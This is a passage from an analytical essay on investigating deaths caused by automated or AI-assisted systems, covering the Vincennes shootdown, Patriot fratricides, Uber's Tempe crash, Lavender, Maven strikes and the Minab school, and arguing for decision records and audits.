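On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The same day Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the civilian air corridor, descending and flying fast towards the ship. He added that electronic signals had suggested an F-14 fighter.

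The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded its radar data on tape. A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the tapes to reconstruct the flight, and most of Crowe's account turned out to be wrong. The airliner had stayed inside the corridor, climbed steadily since take-off and transmitted a civilian code. Aegis had measured its altitude correctly, but crew members called out that it was descending.

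The inquiry traced the supposed fighter to a sailor who had probably read the wrong aircraft's identification code. To read a code, he had to place a marker over the aircraft's position. He seems to have left the marker near the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. After he reported a possible F-14, other people interpreted what they saw to fit. The captain, Will Rogers, had only a few minutes to decide, and nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's radio warnings. He also knew that an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the US frigate *Stark* the year before, and that the *Stark* had never fired back.

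The crew went wrong by disregarding correct readings, so automation bias doesn't explain these deaths. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Sharkey's account fits better: people look for evidence that confirms a suspicion. The displays made the mistake easier to make, since the large screens didn't show altitude. A smaller readout gave the current altitude but not whether it was rising, so sailors had to compare successive numbers during a gun battle.

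Some later analysts suspect another cause, that some of the crew correctly read out data for the wrong aircraft. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number was then assigned to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's falling altitude.

The US government accepted the inquiry's explanation of human error under stress and disciplined nobody. Iran rejected it and sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Within weeks, investigators could tell from the tapes what the airliner had been doing, but they could not tell from them whether Rogers had good enough reasons for believing otherwise.

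### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles

On 23 March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its crew of two. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

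A British board of inquiry worked out how the first mistake happened. The Tornado's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were broad because they had to cover many kinds used around the world. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given the crew a fuller picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited a little, the Tornado would have changed course and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

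The board could explain the classification because engineers had written down the criteria. If a neural network had made the classification, the board would have known the flight path and the result but not the rule that connected them.

The F/A-18 case is harder to fit into a record of approvals. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had reacted to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. When a new track appeared to be an incoming missile, headquarters ordered a battery to ready its launchers while officers considered what to do. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once. By this account, people approved what they thought was a preparatory step, and nobody decided to shoot.

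John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the human factors in these failures. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attribute an "unacceptable number" of friendly shootdowns to misclassified tracks. They trace much of the difficulty to a change in the operator's job. Earlier air-defence crews controlled each engagement themselves, whereas Patriot crews mostly supervise a computer that does so. People who supervise tend to lose their skill at the task and their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A Patriot operator could know that the screen showed "anti-radiation missile" but have no idea whether such a missile was likely to come from that direction.

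Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operators only monitored it. They argue that modern threats arrive too fast for unaided crews, and they do not conclude that people should take back control. They want designers and trainers to find out what the supervisor's job involves, which they say nobody understood well.

### The test car in Tempe

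On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The city's police chief said the next day that the crash would have been hard to avoid in any kind of car, because Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows. Police then released a video in which she appears only at the last moment.

The car's own sensors had detected her much earlier. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) rebuilt the last seconds from data that the car had stored, including the software's changing labels for her:

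| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her; labelled "vehicle" |
| 5.2 | Laser sensor detected her; labelled "other", not moving |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not moving |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane |
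| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering no longer possible; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Delay ended; car began to slow and sounded an alarm |

The software could not label her "pedestrian", because its designers hadn't provided for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Each time it changed the label, it also ignored her earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, and they had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while their software was driving.

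The record allows a rough estimate of how much the delay raised the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her, travelling at about 43 miles per hour. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of the actual 39.

A camera inside the car recorded the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and repeatedly looking down, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had recently stopped putting a second employee in each car. The software first warned her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to do anything useful.

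The data do not show why the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle. The NTSB could still show that changing labels led the software to lose the history of her movement, and Uber could fix that without making the classifier easier to understand. A heat map might have highlighted the bicycle's frame, but it would not have shown the lost history or the delay. Uber could also run the recorded sensor data through revised software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

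This case is the best evidence that a record can succeed where an explanation of the network would fail. But that success depended on the car surviving, Uber cooperating with an agency that had the power to demand evidence, and the worst faults being in rules that engineers had written. If the classifier had confidently labelled Herzberg a plastic bag throughout, investigators could have found the mistake in the same record, but not how to prevent it.

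The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its operators or deal with their complacency, and it criticised Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The detailed record had shown how many people contributed to the death, but only the person nearest to it was convicted, as Bo warns can happen.

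### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that at one stage it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Airwars, a non-profit that documents civilian harm in war, quotes one of them in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to *+972*, the check often meant making sure the person was a man.

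One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five or six working weeks. Twenty seconds leaves no time for the independent checks that the law of war appears to require wherever they are feasible.

The officers also said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand early in the war, found about 90% of them correct, and then received permission to use the lists widely. If the same error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. With a sample of 300, chance alone would allow anything from about 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate depends more on what counts as a mistake, since someone who counts a police officer or a former member as a fighter will find fewer mistakes than someone who doesn't. The error rate also covers only names on a list, so it doesn't measure how many of those people the army attacked,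 how many mistakes the 20-second check caught, or how many relatives and neighbours died with the target.

The Israeli army disputed the account. It told the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target complied with international law and the army's own rules. Part of the disagreement may be between rules and practice, since a rule can require an independent check while the people applying it spend 20 seconds on each name. But the army and the officers also disagree about what the software is, which is harder to reconcile.

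The army has been more open about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In November 2023 it said on its website that the Gospel helped produce targets quickly, and that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Like a low rejection rate, a complete match could mean that the machine was always right or that analysts always agreed with it.

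No independent investigator has published approval times from the systems' logs, or compared a sample of recommendations with what soldiers or relatives later found. The public therefore has to weigh anonymous witnesses with first-hand knowledge against an official denial. If the army recorded when each name appeared and when it was approved, it could quickly prove or disprove the claim of 20-second approvals.

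### "No way of knowing" in Iraq

The US military's main AI targeting programme, Project Maven, uses computer vision to find objects in drone footage, satellite images and radar data. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines these detections with other intelligence and moves possible targets through the steps towards an attack. If "AI" was used in a strike, software may therefore have found the target, ranked it, or only passed its file from one officer to the next.

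On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian death in the strikes, and Airwars identified al-Rawi as the victim. His family received a letter of condolence that did not describe how he had died, and they say they received no compensation.

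Asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, a CENTCOM spokesperson told Airwars and the *Independent* that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described. The spokesperson was talking about one strike, but news reports have since repeated more broadly that the US military cannot tell whether it used AI in the 2024 strikes.

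The two statements can both be true, because an investigation that never looked for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says they cover whether civilians were harmed but have not so far covered the technology used to select the target. Still, the first statement sounds like a finding, and the second shows that little evidence supported it. Together they show that the people answering for a death could not, or did not, connect it to a record of the software used, though neither is an admission that the military kept no data anywhere.

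That should be possible now. The US agency that runs Maven's computer vision said last year that it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If the notice stays attached when a product goes into a target file, an investigator could at least find out whether to look for a model and which one. The invented record for the truck held far more, but even one such line would have been enough to give al-Rawi's family an answer.

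Maven's role in another case took longer to emerge. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, a helicopter attacked a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. Citing a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never published the results of a second review.

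If Manson's account is accurate, the software may have made no mistake, since there was a vehicle where it detected one. But someone still had to conclude that the people in the vehicle were a threat. A faithful explanation of the detection would not cover that conclusion, and the only public account of it came from outside the military.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Sources differ about how many people died:

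| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 students |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| News reports of the preliminary US inquiry, March | At least 175, mostly children |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

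Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not independently confirm the ambassador's figure. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, gives the state media's count, and Military Times gives the count from UN and Iranian officials. The difference between 168 children and 168 people may be a reporter's slip. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that every figure came from the Iranian government. The US government had confirmed none of them at the time, though nobody seriously disputes that a large number of children died.

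As with the airliner in 1988, later findings contradicted the first official explanation. President Trump initially blamed Iran, but within two weeks a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that CENTCOM had hit the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. In July, Trump still told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

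Officials involved in the full investigation have since described it anonymously in a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Years earlier, analysts had correctly classified the site as part of a military compound. By 2017 builders had walled the school off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and wrote a note about them, but the note was in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, much like the invented pipe-depot report that never reached the operator's screen.

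Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

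The officials also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. According to one person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

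Headlines that blame AI for the strike claim more than this evidence supports. People had classified the site before Maven received it, so nobody has shown that an algorithm mistook a school for a base. Nobody has published how Maven ranked the site or what the commander saw. The officials describe something like an omission error, in which people took the absence of a warning as reassurance. The software may never have been designed to give that warning. In May, Lyngaas reported that it was not yet clear whether AI had contributed. The officials' later statements make it more likely that reliance on AI contributed, but they are second-hand accounts of a report that outsiders have not read.

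"Listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility" might have faithfully explained Maven's recommendation and still been useless. The date someone last checked the listing would have been more useful, especially beside a recent satellite image. Planners could have understood both without knowing anything about the software.

A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The mission's report doesn't bind any court.

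The officials said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished in October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that senior officials intended to hold it until at least after the elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, so the 30 days would not have begun.

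### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Single cases can't show whether targeting software makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. In November 2026 Airwars tried to address this with its own records of alleged US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 according to Manson. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

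| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The third row follows from the first two. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same after Maven arrived, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came with the increase in strikes, and about 19 with the increase in deaths per strike.

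The rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. But earlier in 2017, President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, an attacker needed near certainty that the target was there and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike. Because the rules changed before Maven arrived, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules.

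The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. The difference between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily be due to chance. The counts are minimums that depend on who reported a strike and whether anyone could reach the place. Most importantly, nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. If it played a part in only ten of the 153, we could learn almost nothing about Maven from the comparison.

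Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair reading. The evidence doesn't support advocates' claim that AI makes targeting more precise, but it doesn't support the opposite claim either. A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could make that comparison if it had recorded which strikes used Maven.

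Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The figures also don't distinguish vehicles the software missed from rocks it called vehicles, and only the second kind of mistake would lead directly to a wrongful strike.

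### Auditing decisions

Witnesses discussed the missing records in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who writes on military ethics, said lawmakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is. Military Times reports that he wanted them to ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that a small change in the input can greatly change such a system's output, and that people may be unable to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation.

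Chapa's warning matters most for what happens inside the model. As far as anyone knows, much of what went wrong in Minab happened outside it, in databases, staffing and deadlines that investigators could trace through ordinary documents. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that pressing the approval button doesn't demonstrate that a person is in control. She wanted tests under realistic time pressure, and systems whose decisions people can trace from development to use.

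Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed a simpler change. The Pentagon already has to send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, and she wants it to state there whether AI contributed to each incident. Somebody would have to define "contributed", because a strike can pass through Maven without an algorithm choosing the target. The reporting would also depend on staff and systems the Pentagon is losing. In May its inspector general found that the department had lost or moved people who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for managing the data.

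Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research organisation, asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. He also cautioned against blaming AI for everything, because it can help people check intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. Software that did this well might have detected the football pitch in Minab.

### The decisions that nobody investigates

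All these inquiries began with a death, so they cannot show how often people follow a machine without causing harm. Suppose operators accept 9,500 of 10,000 recommendations without checking and check the other 500. If 19 of the unchecked decisions and one of the checked ones kill the wrong person, both groups have the same rate of one death in 500 decisions, which is no evidence that checking helped. But an investigator who read only the files on those 20 deaths would probably blame deference, because 95% of them followed unchecked approval.

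Deferring to a machine also prevents deaths, but inquiries rarely examine those cases because nobody died. The US Army credited Patriot with hitting nine Iraqi missiles in the 2003 war, and the crews trusted it in much the same way as those who shot down the two aircraft. If the crew of the *Vincennes* had trusted the machine, they would probably have spared the 290 people they killed. Inquiries rarely cover decisions to overrule a machine either, unless the result was a disaster or, as with Petrov, the danger was extraordinary.

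The commission opened its hearing with Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that reacted only to the gun might have killed them. But people remember such stories because they end well, and the stories cannot be used to estimate how often a soldier sees panic in the face of someone who is about to attack.

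An army would have to examine ordinary decisions to find out how often operators are right to follow a machine. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Auditors could draw 300 of these at random and establish what each one hit. If all 300 targets matched their files, the true share of wrong targets could still be as high as 1%, or about 135 strikes. Auditors would also need a sample of rejected recommendations, because launchers that operators wrongly spared would not appear in an inquiry into mistaken strikes.
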